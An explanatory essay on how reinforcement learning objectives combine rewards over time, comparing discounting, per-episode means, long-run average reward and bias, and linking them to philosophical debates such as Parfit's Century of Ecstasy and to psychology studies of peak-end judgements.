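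A factor that varies from state to state does fit. The supplement to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* gives a step on the high path a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, so staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. One extra step before jumping gives 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required. In general, Pitis derives from seven axioms that the value of an action has the form

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′)],

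where s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and E is the average over what might happen. Γ is the new discount factor. One of the axioms requires that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions agree with tomorrow's, which excludes the kind of inconsistency that Strotz described.

For Routes A and B, this could limit the small gains without penalizing the delay. Suppose the designer sets Γ to 0.95 on Route A's steps and to 1 on the journey to Route B's reward. An endless Route A is then worth 20, and Route B is worth its full 100 however long the journey takes. If the agent can switch to Route B later, each minor step earns 1 but reduces the value of the 100 still ahead by 5, so the agent has a reason to leave Route A. The drawback is that the designer has to know beforehand which steps are minor, and a designer who knows that could simply give them less reward.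 Setting Γ to 1 on the journey also removes any incentive to hurry.

Pitis even allows Γ to exceed 1 in places, provided that future reward is discounted in the long run. In a variant of the cliff example, the agent slips off the high path half the time. A factor of 1.5 there would still discount future reward on average, because the agent has only a 50% chance of staying on the path to collect it.

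A fixed γ can still be adequate if only the best policy's behaviour matters. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the true utility of every first action followed by optimal behaviour. This reward equals the utility of the action minus γ times the expected utility of the state it leads to. But to write it down, the designer must already know the utility of every state under the best policy. The result also doesn't guarantee that other policies are ranked correctly, and the cliff example shows that their order can be reversed. That matters for training, since an agent may never find the best policy. Pitis leaves it to future experiments to test whether a variable factor is useful in practice.

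Later theoretical work has mostly accepted the case for a flexible discount. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis with a normative argument that a fixed discount can't capture all the preferences people might consider rational, and one of their own axioms generalises two of Pitis's. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also derives a discount factor that depends on state and action, but gives it a fixed upper bound. In economics, John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang arrived at a condition much like Pitis's. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, they let the factor depend on the state and require it to be below 1 only on average in the long run.

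*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) deals with a harder case, in which one agent serves several objectives with different discount factors. Suppose one objective uses 0.9 and another uses 0.99, and the agent must choose between a reward of 2 for the first and a reward of 1 for the second. If the choice is immediate, the agent takes the 2. If the choice is 20 steps away, the discounted values are about 0.24 and 0.82, so the agent plans to take the 1. But when it reaches that step, discounting starts again from the present, and it takes the 2. To keep to its original plan, the agent needs rewards that depend on its history, such as how many steps have passed, as well as on its current state and action.

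## Averages: per-episode means and long-run rates

Discounting limits Route A's return by giving less weight to later rewards, including large ones. Averaging weights every step equally but still keeps Route A from scoring higher by running longer, because its average reward is 1 at any length. But people use "average" for several different calculations, which give different answers about whether Route A or Route B is better.

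The simplest average is the mean over a fixed number of steps. If every run lasts 1,000 steps, taking the mean divides every total by 1,000, which doesn't change their order. A 1,000-step Route A has a mean of 1, and Route B followed by 999 idle steps has a mean of 0.1, so Route A still ranks higher.

### Dividing by a trajectory's own length

The per-episode mean divides each episode's total reward by its number of steps. Route A's mean is 1 at every length and Route B's is 100, so Route B ranks first however long Route A runs. The rule isn't Archimedean, since repeating a reward never lifts the mean above that reward. It also removes the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to every reward shifts every mean by the same amount and preserves the order.

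Wolfgang Schwarz grants both advantages in *Aggregating utility across time*, then gives two counterexamples. In one, a long, terrible life has a utility of −10 at every stage, and a short life has a single stage at −11. The mean ranks the long life higher, at −10 against −11, even if it lasts a thousand stages. The sum ranks the long life lower once it reaches two stages, at −20 against −11.

In the other counterexample, a happy life of six stages at 10 continues in one of two ways:

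| Ending | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| One stage at −5 | 55 | 55/7 ≈ 7.86 |
| Three stages at 3 | 69 | 69/9 ≈ 7.67 |

Ending on a miserable stage gives a higher mean than ending on three tolerable ones. The third tolerable stage causes the reversal, since the mean would be 8.25 with only two.

Schwarz allows that someone might have these preferences, and objects only to the claim that rationality requires them. But the miserable ending is also pointwise dominated if steps after the end count as zero, since it gives −5, 0, 0 where the other gives 3, 3, 3. So the per-episode mean can rank a dominated sequence above the one that dominates it, which a sum with positive weights never does. Route B is a simpler example, because its mean is 100 by itself but falls to 50.5 if the agent adds one small gain afterwards.

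A defender of the mean could refuse to count the missing steps as zero, since averaging is meant to leave them out. That answers the Route B case but not Schwarz's. At every stage that both lives contain, the life with the tolerable ending is at least as good, and at the seventh stage it is better by 8.

The mean also makes the decision to continue depend on past rewards. One more step raises the mean only if its reward is above the mean so far, so the run's average replaces zero as the threshold for continuing. An agent that has averaged 10 should refuse a step worth 9, while one that has averaged −10 should accept a step worth −9, even if both are in the same state with the same options. After collecting Route B's 100, an agent should turn down a thousand more steps worth 99 each because they would lower its mean.

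This can also make the agent abandon its plan. At the start of the happy life, an agent that maximises the mean plans to finish with the −5. If it recalculates after the sixth stage and considers only the remaining rewards, it compares −5 with 3 and chooses the tolerable ending. To follow its original plan, it has to remember the number of rewards it has received and their total. This is easy to arrange, and *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes a mean one reward at a time from just those two figures. It is harder to justify letting an agent's history decide whether a step worth 9 is worth taking.

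Schwarz's coin example, in which minimizing the summed error required 99% confidence that a fair coin had landed tails, has a counterpart for the mean. In this version, you remember that heads would mean an early death, so if you survive, you soon learn that the coin landed tails. Let x again be your confidence in heads on waking, and suppose that if the coin landed tails, you live through n stages and hold that confidence only in the first. Heads gives an average error of (1 − x)², and tails gives x²/n, because the later stages contain no error. The combined error is smallest at x = n/(n + 1), which is 99% confidence in heads when there are 99 stages.

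The mean and the sum each give the sensible answer, 50%, in a case where the other fails. The mean does so if you never find out how the coin landed, and the sum does so if you find out after one stage.

### The long-run rate

An endless task has no final length to divide by. The usual substitute is the gain, the value that the average approaches as the number of steps grows:

g = limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T].

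Dewanto and Gallagher trace the use of the average-reward criterion to Ronald Howard in 1960 and present it as a way to handle undiscounted totals that may be infinite. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the criterion arises naturally in continuing tasks and long-running control systems.

Route A, continued forever, has a gain of 1. Route B earns 100 once and zero from then on, so its average after T steps is 100/T, which approaches zero. Replacing 100 with any finite reward R gives the same limit, so Route B always has the lower gain, even though it had the higher per-episode mean at every length of Route A.

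The gain ignores every finite stretch of a trajectory, good or bad. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, calls this the standard criticism of the criterion and gives an example. An agent chooses between two reward sequences:

- 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
- c, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

The second sequence is the first delayed by one step, with a reward of c at the start. Both have a gain of 1, so the first counts as optimal however large c is. The gain therefore fails Jonsson's monotonicity condition, which requires a sequence to rank above any sequence it pointwise dominates. This failure is milder than the per-episode mean's, because the gain can tie a dominated sequence with the one that dominates it but can't rank the dominated one higher.

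The loss can even be unlimited. Suppose an agent on Route A earns nothing on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 1 on all other steps. These gaps become so rare that its gain is still 1, but its total keeps falling further behind that of an uninterrupted Route A. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for agents whose actions can depend on their history. Such an agent can be optimal by the long-run average while its cumulative shortfall grows without limit.

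Rewards that fade toward zero also vanish from the long-run average. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a bonus for each observation, which shrinks as the observation becomes familiar. In the paper's example, every policy has an infinite total reward and a gain (long-run average reward) of zero, so neither criterion distinguishes between policies. The total over a finite horizon does distinguish between them when the horizon is 64 steps or more.

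The gain works much better when an excellent outcome lasts. An agent that travels for 100 steps at zero reward and then receives 100 per step forever has a gain of 100, and would have the same gain if the journey were longer. With discounting, this agent sets out only if γ is high enough, a tuning step the gain doesn't need.

### Gain first, bias second

The reward that the gain leaves out is called the bias. It measures how much an agent collects above or below its long-run rate before settling into that rate. Dewanto and Gallagher give the expansion that connects both quantities to discounting. For a policy with gain g and bias h, the discounted value is

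V = g/(1 − γ) + h + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

Route A's discounted value is 1/(1 − γ), so g = 1 and h = 0. Route B's discounted value is 100 for every γ, so g = 0 and h = 100. The same calculation works for other ways of combining the routes.

| What the agent does | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Route A for ever | 1 | 0 |
| Takes Route B, then earns nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Takes Route A for 1,000 steps, then earns nothing | 0 | 1,000 |
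| Takes Route B, then collects small gains for ever | 1 | 99 |
| Travels for 100 steps, then earns 100 per step for ever | 100 | −10,000 |

The last bias is negative because each step of the journey earns 100 less than the eventual rate.

As γ approaches 1, g/(1 − γ) grows without limit while h stays fixed, so a higher gain eventually outweighs any finite advantage in bias. In the fork this happens at γ = 0.99, the same threshold that discounting gave. In the limit, policies are ranked lexicographically, by gain first and by bias only to break ties. Parfit's lexical superiority gave this kind of priority to the best things, but here the long-run rate has priority, and no single excellent outcome can make up for a lower rate.

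Even a very small difference in gain decides the ranking. Suppose one agent takes Route B and then earns 0.999 per step forever, while another earns 1 per step from the start. The second agent needs about 99,000 steps to catch up, but it ranks first because its gain is higher.

Bias settles many cases that the gain leaves tied, but not all. Suppose Route B stays available for ever and the agent can return to small gains after taking it. If the agent takes Route B after k steps, its discounted value is 1/(1 − γ) + 99γᵏ. Its gain is 1 whether or not it ever takes Route B. Its bias is 99 for every k, and 0 if it never takes Route B. So an agent that maximises only the gain can put off the 100 for ever, and one that also maximises bias can put it off for any finite time. Blackwell optimality rules out any delay, because it requires a policy to be optimal for every γ from some threshold up to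 1, and 99γᵏ is largest when k = 0.

Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe a hierarchy of such criteria, from gain through bias to Blackwell optimality, and call the gain "often too asymptotic". They also show that a tie-break can be fragile when the agent has to learn the rewards from noisy samples. In their example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. The first policy is better if θ is zero, because of its immediate rewards, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. No statistical test can establish that θ is exactly zero, so a learner may find the right policy without ever being able to certify it. Their algorithm treats near-ties as ties, with a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulate, and its probability of error goes to zero.

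The overtaking criterion compares running totals in the long run, much as Bowling and colleagues did for endless tasks. It needs neither γ nor the limit of an average. Route A's total stays higher from step 101 onward, so Route A ranks first again.

An overtaking-optimal policy may not exist. In Jonsson's example, the first sequence's lead over the second alternates forever between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, so neither sequence overtakes the other. A variant called average overtaking uses the long-run average of the lead, which is 1 − c, so the agent should accept the delay if c is more than 1, the average reward per step.

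Gain, Blackwell optimality and both forms of overtaking all rank an endless Route A above Route B. Jonsson helps explain this agreement by proving a result about rankings that meet five conditions, including monotonicity and indifference to swapping the rewards of two steps. Among policies whose actions depend only on the current state, any policy that is optimal under such a ranking is also optimal under average overtaking. A designer who wants to favor Route B without discounting, while treating its end as an endless run of zeros, must therefore give up at least one of the five conditions.

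### What comes after the end

The per-episode mean and the gain disagree sharply because they treat the end of an episode differently. The mean is taken over Route B's single step, while the gain is taken over an endless run in which all but one of the rewards are zero. Tang and colleagues define reward sequences as stopping at a terminal state, so the same definition works for any aggregation rule. Adding zeros after the end never changes a sum, but adding 999 of them reduces Route B's mean from 100 to 0.1.

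A third possibility is that the courier goes back for another parcel after each delivery, so the end of one run is the start of the next. The courier's gain is then the reward from one round trip divided by the number of steps in the trip.

| What follows Route B's reward | Route B's average | Route A's average | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward for ever | 0 | 1 | Route A |
| Nothing, and the step count stops | 100 | 1 | Route B |
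| An immediate restart | 100 | 1 | Route B |
| A restart after 199 steps at zero reward | 0.5 | 1 | Route A |

If the courier restarts at once but has to travel for T steps before each delivery, its gain is 100/(T + 1), which exceeds Route A's for journeys of up to 98 steps. Under discounting, with a single delivery, no value of γ put Route B first once the journey reached 37 steps. Route B stays ahead for longer journeys in the restart model because that model counts the time a quick delivery saves.

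If the run never stops, the choice of zero point also doesn't affect a ranking by gain, because adding a constant to every reward raises every gain equally. But if Route B ends in a state that gives zero reward forever, subtracting 1.5 from each reward before the end lowers Route A's gain to −0.5 and leaves Route B's at 0, which reverses the order.

If Route A must also end eventually, the gain can't rank the routes under the zero-state model. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that every policy then has a gain of zero and a bias equal to its plain total reward. Using the bias to break the tie therefore restores the ranking that favors many small rewards, and Route A is ahead from step 101.

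None of these models is correct for every task. A restart suits a courier with a queue of parcels, but is wrong for a rescue robot with one person to save, because the robot can't repeat the rescue.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested how much the choice matters. They trained four standard algorithms to make five simulated robots move forward as fast as possible. If a robot fell or flipped over, the simulator reset it to a starting position and applied a penalty of 10. In the episodic version of each task, the agent optimised only the rewards up to that reset, while in the continuing version it also optimised the rewards after it. They then ran every trained policy for 10,000 steps in the continuing version.

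The policies trained with continuing rewards had the higher reward per step in 16 of the 20 pairings of robot and algorithm, although some of the differences were within the noise. They also reset more often in 13 of the 20. The contrast was greatest for the humanoid robot. With one algorithm, SAC, the continuing policy earned 8.01 per step and reset about 164 times, or once every 61 steps, while the episodic policy earned 6.16 and reset between one and two times. An agent learns to move cautiously when a fall ends the episode, but when a fall only subtracts 10 from the reward and the run continues, moving fast can earn enough to make up for falling.

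A designer who wants fewer falls can raise the penalty for them. Raising it from 1 to 100 cut resets for the humanoid trained with SAC from about 215 to about 2, while its reward per step before penalties barely changed, from 7.64 to 7.61. The penalty made much less difference for some other pairings of algorithm and task, and for a few it increased the number of resets.

### Learning a long-run rate

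Researchers who want a high gain often still train with a discounted sum and treat γ as a computational aid. In theory, moving γ closer to 1 brings the discounted objective closer to the gain, but Wan and colleagues found that raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually made the trained agents worse. Adding 100 to every reward was far more damaging, and several agents ended up performing worse than random actions, even though this change can't affect how policies rank by gain in a continuing task.

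The expansion of discounted value suggests why. The term g/(1 − γ) is the same for every state the agent keeps visiting, so it doesn't help the agent choose an action. An extra 100 per step adds 10,000 to the value of every state at γ = 0.99, and 100,000 at γ = 0.999. The agent's network has to estimate this shared amount accurately enough to detect the small differences between states.

Reward centring, a method from Naik and colleagues (2024), subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward, which removes most of the shared term. In Wan and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, it improved reward per step by 9% to 158% on average, depending on the algorithm, though the top figure comes almost entirely from one swimming task. Centring also made the agents insensitive to constants added to the rewards, but very high values of γ still hurt performance on the larger tasks.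 *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), a study of robot learning without scheduled resets, also reports worse performance at large γ in some tasks.

Theorists use discounting in a similar way. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) study an agent that samples the results of each action from a simulator, builds a model from the samples and solves it with a suitably chosen γ. They show that the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best gain grows in proportion to H/ε², where H is one plus the difference between the highest and lowest bias of any state under the best behaviour. So learning takes more samples when the starting state has a large effect on early rewards, even if only the long-run rate counts.

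That spread is a useful measure when the agent can recover from its mistakes, which it can't do if Route B ends the task. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, deal with irrevocable choices of this kind, such as a robot going down a slope too steep to climb again. Their algorithm first finds the groups of states the agent can move around in indefinitely, then learns the best gain within each group and decides where the agent should settle. The basic version reaches the best gain but can perform poorly on the way there. Two extensions consistently improved early performance in the experiments, and one of them aims directly for a near-optimal bias. All three algorithms need to know in advance which states each action can lead to.

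Yu and Heidt's account of undiscounted totals also shows where Routes A and B fall outside the standard theory. In one well-understood class of total-reward problems, at least one policy always finishes, and any policy that might never finish has a total of minus infinity from at least one state. Sutton and Barto's maze, with a reward of −1 per step, meets both conditions. If Route A never ends, its total reward is plus infinity, so the usual guarantee that the best policy finishes doesn't apply.

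## Is a long run of small gains really worse?

The case against the sum depends on a designer who prefers Route B to Route A however long Route A runs. Philosophers have argued for almost a century about the same preference between lives, which J. M. E. McTaggart thought mistaken. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, starts from a passage in McTaggart's *The Nature of Existence* (1927) that compares a human life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart let the human life last a million years and concluded that the oyster-like life would still be better if it went on long enough, and eventually a million times better. Most later writers treat this conclusion as a problem to solve.

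The formula n > mR/ε gives how long the oyster-like life must last to be the better one. If a human year is worth ten thousand oyster years, the two lives tie when the oyster-like life reaches ten billion years, and the oyster-like life is a million times better after 10¹⁶ years.

Roger Crisp's 1997 version, known as Haydn and the oyster, compares the composer's life with that of an oyster that has only small, simple pleasures but can live as long as you like. The case challenges hedonists, who hold that only pleasure makes a life go well, because they seem forced to rank the oyster's life first. Lee remarks in *The Neutrality of Life* that few people think the oyster's long life can be better than an excellent human one.

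Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, compares two futures for one person. The Century of Ecstasy is another hundred years of extremely high quality. The Drab Eternity is a life that lasts for ever but is always barely worth living, with nothing bad in it and only muzak and potatoes as good things. Parfit would choose the Century and expects that many people would agree. He acknowledges that adding up the days would eventually put the Drab Eternity first, but he rejects that way of comparing the two. He says that each drab day would have some value for him, but that no amount of that value could be as good for him as the Century.

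Some apparent cases are really disagreements about where to set zero. Lee describes an empty life that lasts indefinitely, with no pleasure, pain, desire or knowledge. Anyone who thinks each year of being alive has a fixed positive value must rank this life above an excellent one, even one that lasts 999,999,999,999,999 years. Lee concludes that being alive is worth zero in itself. A constant survival reward for a robot has the same effect as the fixed yearly value, and a designer who dislikes the effect can remove the reward. The oyster is a harder case because nearly everyone accepts that its mild pleasure is good.

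### Whether small goods keep adding up

Kraut lists four ways to resist McTaggart. The first is that an oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts, so it can't add up its good moments or care about the total, and its life doesn't get better with each passing day. That may be right about oysters, but it doesn't apply to the Drab Eternity, because a person living it remembers yesterday and expects tomorrow. It doesn't apply to the can-collecting robot either, since the people who want the cans can do the adding.

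Two more of Kraut's options involve diminishing value. The oyster's pleasure might stop being good for it after a few days or years, or each further day might add less than the one before, so that the total approaches a limit. If each day is worth 99% of the previous one, an endless oyster life is worth no more than 100 of its first days. Unlike discounting, this reduces only the value of the oyster's pleasure, so the excellent outcome keeps its full value and can remain better however long the oyster lives.

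Kraut prefers the remaining option, that some goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of a lower good. Even supposing that the oyster's pleasure never fades or loses value, he judges its life inferior. If a sceptic asks why enough pleasure shouldn't eventually outweigh everything else, he replies that no explanation is needed, because our experience of both kinds of good makes the judgement self-evident. This won't persuade anyone who, like McTaggart, doesn't share the judgement. Kraut also offers the analogy that a student who writes many C papers is worse than one who writes fewer A papers. But a grade average gives the same result, so the analogy supports averaging as well as it does higher and lower orders of value.

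One value can be superior to another in a stronger or a weaker sense. The philosopher James Griffin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, says that one value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. He calls a weaker relation discontinuity, and in one form of it, enough of the first value outranks any amount of the second. Cardinal Newman took the stronger view when he held that a single venial sin would be worse than extreme agony for all mankind. Kraut and Parfit need only the weaker view, as does Stuart Rachels, who holds that no duration of a mild pleasure equals a month of ecstasy. In the fork, a designer with the stronger view would rank one step at 100 above any Route A, while a designer with the weaker view might do so only if the excellent outcome lasted for ten steps.

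These views are usually traced to Mill, whose doctrine of higher pleasures Alexander used to argue against real-valued rewards. In *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, Saunders disputes the reading that higher pleasures lexically dominate lower ones. He argues that Mill treats quality and quantity as independent properties that can trade off against each other, as they do with wine. Saunders thinks Mill can still answer the problem of Haydn and the oyster. With a constant exchange rate, a long enough oyster life would again rank above Haydn's, so anyone who defends this answer needs a rate that gets worse for the oyster as its life gets longer.

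Henry Sidgwick thought that every comparison of pleasures by quality must be reduced to a comparison by quantity. Parfit replies that this follows only if the value of all pleasures lies on one scale, which he denies.

### From ecstasy to the oyster in small steps

The main argument against superiority is what philosophers call a spectrum argument. It links two extremes through a series of cases that each differ only slightly from the next, without adding anything up. For example, the first life might last 100 years at a quality of 100, with each later life twice as long as the one before it but 10% lower in quality.

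| Life | Quality | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 90 | 200 |
| 3rd | 81 | 400 |
| 11th | 34.9 | 102,400 |
| 23rd | 9.8 | About 419 million |
| 45th | 0.97 | About 1.8 quadrillion |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The second life is better than the first, because it is only slightly less good at each moment and lasts twice as long.
2. For the same reason, each later life is better than the one before it.
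3. "Better than" is transitive: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.
4. So the 45th life, which is barely worth living, is better than the first.

The argument requires only that some amount of extra time, however large, makes up for each slight loss of quality. The time doesn't have to double. None of the premises refers to a total, so someone who prefers the Century of Ecstasy can't avoid the conclusion simply by refusing to add up value over time.

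Fanciullo's *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* gives a related proof about populations, drawing on work by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, and the proof works equally well for lengths of life. Suppose that no level of quality is superior to the level just below it. Then for any number of years at 100, there is some number of years at 90 that they aren't better than. For that number of years at 90, there is some number at 81, and so on down the series. If "not better than" is also transitive, no number of years at 100 is better than every number of years at 0.97, so the top level isn't superior to the bottom one. Anyone who says that it is must then accept that some level is superior to the one just below it. For instance, some length of life at 34.9 would have to be better than every length at 31.4. That is hard to believe, and it becomes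 harder to believe as the steps between levels get smaller.

Parfit raised this problem against his own view. Mozart and muzak seem in different categories, but Haydn is not far below Mozart, other music is not far below Haydn, and so on in a fairly smooth series down to muzak. Parfit was discussing outcomes for whole populations, and he thought we should resist at the top of the series, by rejecting the change in which Mozart's music is lost. It would be absurd to wait until the choice was between a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro* and a worse one. But he admitted that ranking the best things above any amount of what is nearly as good conflicts with most people's preferences about their own futures, and that the view sometimes seemed "crazy" to him.

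Parfit denies that the series is like the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, so that even no grains make a heap. The puzzle relies on the assumption that each removal makes no difference, whereas each step from ecstasy to the oyster is supposed to be an improvement. Other philosophers think the series could still go wrong because the word "better" is vague.

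Rachels and Larry Temkin reject the third premise, transitivity. They can then say that each life is better than the one before it and that the first is better than the last. But then no life in the series is best, because each is worse than some other. No return can reproduce this ranking, because returns are numbers and "greater than" is transitive for numbers. Fanciullo thinks that giving up such a widely accepted principle causes worse problems than the conclusion it avoids.

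Diminishing value gives a way to reject the second premise instead. Suppose that, at every level of quality, each year is worth 99% of the year before. The first life in the table then has a total of about 6,340, the second about 7,790, the third about 7,950 and the fourth about 7,290. The series improves twice and then gets worse, and from the sixth life onwards every total is below the first. There is no sudden break, because the maximum total at each level is only slightly lower than at the level above. The drawback is that ecstasy also has a maximum total, so ten thousand years of it would be barely better than one thousand.

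### Comparisons without exact units

In his 2016 paper on the repugnant conclusion, Parfit used the idea of imprecise equality to try to keep superiority without a break between neighbours. Fanciullo explains the idea with Parfit's question of whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Neither seems clearly greater, and it would be odd to call them precisely equal. Yet we can compare scientists with musicians, since Bach was a greater genius than many poor scientists. On Parfit's view, Bach and Einstein may be imprecisely equal. Two things, x and y, are imprecisely equally good if neither is better than the other, but there could be a third thing that is neither better nor worse than x and yet is better or worse than y.

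This undermines the proof about neighbours, because "not better than" is no longer transitive. A successful writer's career may not be better than a banker's, and the banker's may not be better than a slightly less successful writer's, even though the first writing career is better than the second. Similarly, 200 years at 90 might be neither better nor worse than 100 years at 100, because it trades quality for length. If every pair of neighbours is like this, no step is an improvement and no neighbour is superior, but the first life can still be better than the 45th. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) develop this reply, arguing that some members of such a series are only "almost better" than their predecessors and that almost-better isn't transitive.

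The weak point is the individual comparison. A life twice as long at nine-tenths of the quality looks plainly better to many people, and the reply requires them to withdraw that judgement. Chang's *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* describes a "standard view" on which units of value can always measure the difference between ranked items, and any two comparable items are better, worse or equally good. A return assigns every trajectory a number, so comparing trajectories by return assumes this view. An agent trained on a return can be indifferent between two trajectories, but then any small bonus to either breaks the tie, which doesn't happen with the writer and the banker.

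Fanciullo argues that Parfit's solution leads back to something close to the conclusion it was meant to avoid. His first objection keeps quality fixed and varies only length. He compares a population of people who have the best lives with a far larger population whose lives are of the same quality but last one minute. Differences in length are precise, so 20 seconds of a pain is exactly twice as bad as 10 seconds of it. The comparison therefore involves no imprecision, and the larger population must be better as long as it contains more ecstasy in total.

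For his second objection, Fanciullo adds a hundred drab but worthwhile years to each of these one-minute lives, with the minute of ecstasy spread across them. The new lives lose nothing good, so this population should be better than the one-minute lives and, by transitivity, better than the original population. But each life differs from an entirely drab one by only a minute. A defender might say that the drab years differ in quality from the ecstasy, which makes the comparison imprecise. Fanciullo answers that imprecision needs a trade-off, and adding the drab years involves none, just as a banker who also gets some mildly rewarding writing work has a better career than one who doesn't.

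Parfit considered a similar outcome in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* and found it hard to believe, but less repugnant than one in which the best things are gone. The objection is even weaker for a single life. A life with 101 years of ecstasy, scattered in single minutes over billions of drab years, contains more of everything good than the Century does, and the same person gets all of it. Someone who believes in superiority could reasonably accept that it is better. Likewise, in the fork, few designers would object to an agent that takes Route B and then collects small gains.

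*Weak Superiority, Imprecise Equality and the Repugnant Conclusion* is more favourable to Parfit's view, suggesting that a version of it may be largely defensible without his assumption that extra small goods never diminish in value. This assumption creates a larger difficulty than imprecise equality does. Imprecise equality makes the breaks between neighbouring options less sharp, though it also blurs the differences between the options.

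### How people judge whole sequences

All these arguments rely on people's judgements about very long or very short lives. Psychologists have tested how people judge sequences of different lengths, and the results give some reason to distrust those judgements.

In three studies, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, had people read brief accounts of lives and rate how desirable each life was. In one comparison, a wonderful life ended abruptly or continued for about five more years that were pleasant but less happy. People rated the shorter life higher. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. Conversely, adding moderately bad years to a terrible life made it seem more desirable. Both effects were weaker when the milder years came in the middle of the life instead of at the end. Across the studies, people neglected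 duration when they judged the life as a whole.

These ratings conflict with the sum, but superiority doesn't explain them. The longer life contains every wonderful year of the shorter one plus some pleasant years. If the years after death count as zero, the longer life is at least as good in every year and better in some. Someone who prefers the Century of Ecstasy to the Drab Eternity can still think that adding a few drab years after the Century would improve it slightly. The ratings look more like the per-episode mean. Adding five years at 4 after thirty years at 10 raises the sum from 300 to 320 but lowers the mean from 10 to about 9.1.

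Earlier work had suggested a different formula, based on the worst moment and the last one. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes a study in which people judged another person's discomfort from ratings taken every five minutes. The two series were 2, 5, 8 and 2, 5, 8, 4.

| Rule | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | Worse episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | The longer |
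| Mean | 5 | 4.75 | The shorter |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 | The shorter |

People judged the longer episode much less unpleasant. Across all the series in the study, an unweighted combination of the peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3%. People judged their own experiences similarly. The worst and final moments of a colonoscopy predicted how bad patients later said it had been, while its length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no significant effect.

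Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether this would lead people to choose more pain. In one trial, 32 male students put one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they put the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water gradually warmed to about 15 °C. The order of the trials varied. On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort after 60 seconds was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. It fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds of the long trial, but most students still found that extra time unpleasant.

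The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. In a replication without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 did so. The choice depended on whether students felt the ending improve. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while six of the other 11 chose the short one. Most students remembered which trial was longer, but length had little to do with their choices, which correlated 0.16 with their comparison of the two durations and 0.80 with their comparison of overall discomfort.

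### An error about duration or a standard

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' preference a mistake. They doubt that anyone at the sixtieth second would choose to keep a hand in slowly warming water over drying it with a towel. Fanciullo makes a similar point about philosophical intuitions, arguing that people tend to judge a life by its average happiness and undervalue its length. This may explain why adding drab years to a short, ecstatic life seems to make it worse.

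A defender of the sum can also argue that if people give duration almost no weight, they will prefer the Century of Ecstasy whether or not it is better, so their preference is poor evidence that it is. The preference is even less reliable when the numbers are large, because nobody has a clear picture of the difference between a million drab years and a billion. Parfit dismissed one objection to adding up happiness, Robert Nozick's imaginary monster that enjoys resources far more than anyone else, because we can't imagine such a life even dimly. He thought that a vast number of drab lives was different, since we need only imagine one and then suppose that there are many. A defender of the sum would question whether this lets us grasp the total value of the many.

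The experiments don't rule out superiority, though. The students in the cold-water study neglected duration because they weren't attending to it, and Kahneman and colleagues say that it could well matter for episodes much longer than people expect. Parfit's choice is about duration, and the person choosing knows that the drab life never ends. Kahneman and colleagues also expect the cold-water preference to go away when someone points out the dry towel. But people often still prefer the Century after hearing the argument about totals, as Parfit and Kraut did.

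Ratings of whole lives may also measure something other than the quality of each moment. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* reports that events after a person's death change how people rate the life, including its happiness, even though such events add no moments of experience. The paper observes that most research on endings varies how pleasant they are, not how meaningful. A reader who prefers the life that ends at its height may be judging it as a story. That isn't obviously an error, though the preference doesn't show how much pleasure the life contained.

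Some psychologists' findings might seem to support acting on the bias. If adding a few minutes of milder pain makes a painful procedure seem less bad, perhaps doctors should add them. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the findings raise no serious ethical dilemma, though they may have surprising implications for our unreflective assumptions about pain.

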